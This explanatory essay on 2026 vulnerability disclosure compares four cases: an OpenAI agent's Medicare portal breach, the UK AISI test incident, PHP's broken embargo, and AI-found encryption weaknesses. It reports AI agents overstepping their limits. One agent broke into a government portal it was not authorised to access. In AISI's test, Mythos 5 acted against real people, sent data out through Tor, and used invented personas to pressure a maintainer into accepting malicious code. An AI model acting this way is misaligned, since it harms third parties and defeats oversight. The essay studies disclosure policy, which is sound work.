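No one has publicly proved that the leak came from a Chinese partner, but Microsoft could already see that Chinese law gave its partners conflicting obligations. Microsoft's limit is better designed than most restrictions in this field because it depends on a legal duty rather than nationality, and Beijing could end it by changing that duty. The limit leaves Chinese hospitals and banks less protected, because their security companies now start work on the same day that attackers can begin studying the patch.

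### Four cases from 2026

| Case | When someone found it | Who heard first | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal | By 12 August, for a breach on 19 June | Services Australia, 10 September | By 24 September |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | 28 July | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the same day | 4 August |
| Two flaws in PHP | 11 August, though one dated back to a 2024 audit | PHP's maintainers, then selected distributors | 21 October |
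| Weaknesses in encryption now in use | Not public | The US government | Early December, without the details |

### Ninety-two days to the prime minister's office

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what followed.

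OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of training and test runs. The company told nobody in Australia for another 29 days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company says it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

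The report then went to a public tips inbox at 2.42 am on 10 September. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the email the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

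Word of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI had no record of the breach for the first 54 days, then chose to wait another 29 before reporting it, and the Australian government took the last nine. No data or export law delayed the report. The border may have mattered in a smaller way, since a company with an established contact in the Australian government would hardly have used a public inbox. Reporting laws were little help because they mostly bind the organization that suffers a breach, and Services Australia didn't know it had suffered one.

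Fear of misuse can't justify the 29-day delay in telling the portal's owner about the flaw, because a private warning doesn't help attackers. The flaw stayed open while OpenAI investigated, and the only people who could close it didn't know about it.

OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and on 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers to answer for the incident (The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026)). The company has offered to help Australia work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, which could set a deadline for disclosure.

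Other developers also find these incidents late. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests and on 30 July disclosed three cases in which Claude had got into real companies' systems. The search missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company has notified everyone affected. A short reporting deadline that starts when a developer becomes aware of an incident would not have shortened the seven months between the January incident and its discovery.

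### AISI reports on itself

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, staff had stopped the tests and isolated the machines. They briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

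AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

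Before publishing its report on 4 August, AISI told GitHub, the American platform that hosted the project. The two removed what the agent had left behind and warned the users it had approached. A British government body thus reported on American models to an American company and the affected users within days. The report would have been of little help to a hacker, since the agent relied mainly on lying to people. AISI also had no product to sell and already held the records.

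The report was still embarrassing for AISI, which had given the agents open internet access and had no system monitoring the tests as they ran. Ciaran Martin, who founded the National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring." The safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn agreed that monitoring should have been running, but said the decision to disclose was right. On 23 October AISI (2026) published a study of why the model had behaved this way, and Anthropic published its own, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

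Separation could have prevented this report, because foreign testers can't report incidents with a model they never receive. AISI could test Mythos 5 with its hacking safeguards off only because Anthropic allowed it. Two months later, the White House was asking American companies to delay such access for new models.

### PHP's broken embargo

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% or more of websites. Its maintainers had known about one serious flaw since an audit in 2024 but could not agree on a repair that wouldn't break other software. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security company Calif reported that flaw and a related one after AI tools helped examine the code. Repairing them became the maintainers' top priority (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). They gave the patch in advance to companies that distribute PHP,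 so that all their users could update at once.

The secret was kept for about ten weeks, then leaked over two days. Rumours appeared on social media. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. A forum user who had not heard of the embargo also broke it (Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). Early on 21 October, the software company Chainguard released fixed versions before anyone else, which let attackers study the fix while other users were still waiting for it. The PHP Foundation brought its release forward by a day.

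Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified acting before the embargo ended. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not hold up. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, partly supports Lorenc by dating the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches. But those attempts may have failed, and the foundation found no working exploit among those circulating on the evening before the release.

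Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline as a precaution, and some Japanese banks did the same. By 22 October attackers had made millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. On 28 October, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and reached a network connected to the US government.

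Those break-ins are hard to blame on the leak. Attacks multiplied soon after the patches came out, as they would have after an orderly release, and the leak gave attackers a couple of extra days at most. Machines that will never get a patch are probably the larger problem. Researchers found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them used versions that the project no longer supports.

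The maintainers kept quiet for 71 days because they feared misuse and needed time to write a fix. Borders played no part in the delay. The secrecy ended through accidents and one company's choice. The agreement depended on goodwill, as most such agreements do. In *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (August 2026), the PHP Foundation tells maintainers to agree on the timing with whoever reports the flaw.

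### Encryption and the first government to know

In the fourth case, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in encryption in current use and told the US government first. Most of the world still doesn't have the details. In early December US officials urged organizations to move faster to newer encryption, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discoveries exist, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), so at least one US ally knows something about them. It is unclear when either government learned of the weaknesses.

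The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

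Fear of misuse is a much better reason for secrecy here than in the Medicare case. No single owner can repair encryption, so banks, hospitals and phone makers have to replace it in their own systems. That takes years, and an attacker who learns the method early could read a great deal in the meantime. Anthropic does not keep all such findings secret. On 30 November it published four papers on a different family of encryption after a panel of cryptographers judged that the results did not break the American standards.

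The choice of recipient is more troubling for foreigners. The NSA protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so a weakness that nobody else knows about is useful to it. A US interagency committee decides whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its review. Among those it kept secret was a Windows flaw that it reportedly used for over five years before someone stole the attack tool built on it. In 2017 the WannaCry attack used that tool and disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts.

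Americans have the same suspicion about China's 48-hour rule. The American case differs because the companies chose to report and can still argue with the NSA in public. But these differences are little comfort to a hospital in Lyon that relies on the same encryption and has to wait.

### How long a secret is worth keeping

A report of an unpatched flaw helps attackers, and the SharePoint break-ins show what may happen when early details spread too widely. But keeping a flaw secret helps only until attackers find it themselves. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the PHP flaws independently of Calif, and a criminal with similar tools could have done so too. If the chance of that were 1% a day, it would reach 51% over the 71 days that PHP's maintainers needed.

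Staged disclosure is meant to shorten the dangerous period. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's owner at once, a small group of distributors and defenders gets the details shortly before the patch, and everyone else gets them afterwards. A deadline stops the owner from putting off the fix. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally allows 90 days.

The middle group is difficult because a leak becomes more likely as the group grows. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking, a group of ten has an 18% chance of at least one leak and a group of 50 has a 64% chance. PHP's embargo held until its final days, which suggests giving such a group hours or days of advance notice instead of weeks. Limiting the group's size also means leaving someone out, and national distrust will influence who that is. Excluding companies that must pass the details to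 a government is easier to defend than excluding a country's hospitals, although excluding the companies often excludes the hospitals too.

A report without technical detail can be shared with many more people. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced the affected product and the disclosure deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw to the vendor, but has withheld the technical details. Administrators can then plan for an urgent update. AI makes this approach less safe, because an attacker who knows only that a product contains a serious flaw can use a model to search for it. In PHP's case, rumours and a video were enough for people to start writing exploits.

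Removing detail works much better for reports about how an agent behaved. Other laboratories could learn from AISI's report that agents given a nearly impossible task may start deceiving strangers, and this finding did not need to be hidden from attackers. Aviation has used a similar system since 1976. American pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, not to the regulator that could punish them, and NASA removes names before sharing the lessons.

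The two designs together would have suited the Medicare breach. On 13 August OpenAI could have given Services Australia and the Signals Directorate all the information it had. Other governments could have received a two-sentence warning that an agent under test had entered a public statistics portal in June, with advice to check their own logs. The technical account could have followed once Services Australia had repaired the portal. None of this would have required a treaty or more than a day's work.

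Weaknesses in encryption are harder to handle this way, because too many organizations have to act for a small group to be enough, and naming the weak method shows attackers where to look. Cryptographers from several countries could check the findings in confidence and then publish only their advice on what to replace and by when. If the attack is practical, a sceptical government could also test it without learning how it works, by asking the companies to read a message it had encrypted itself.
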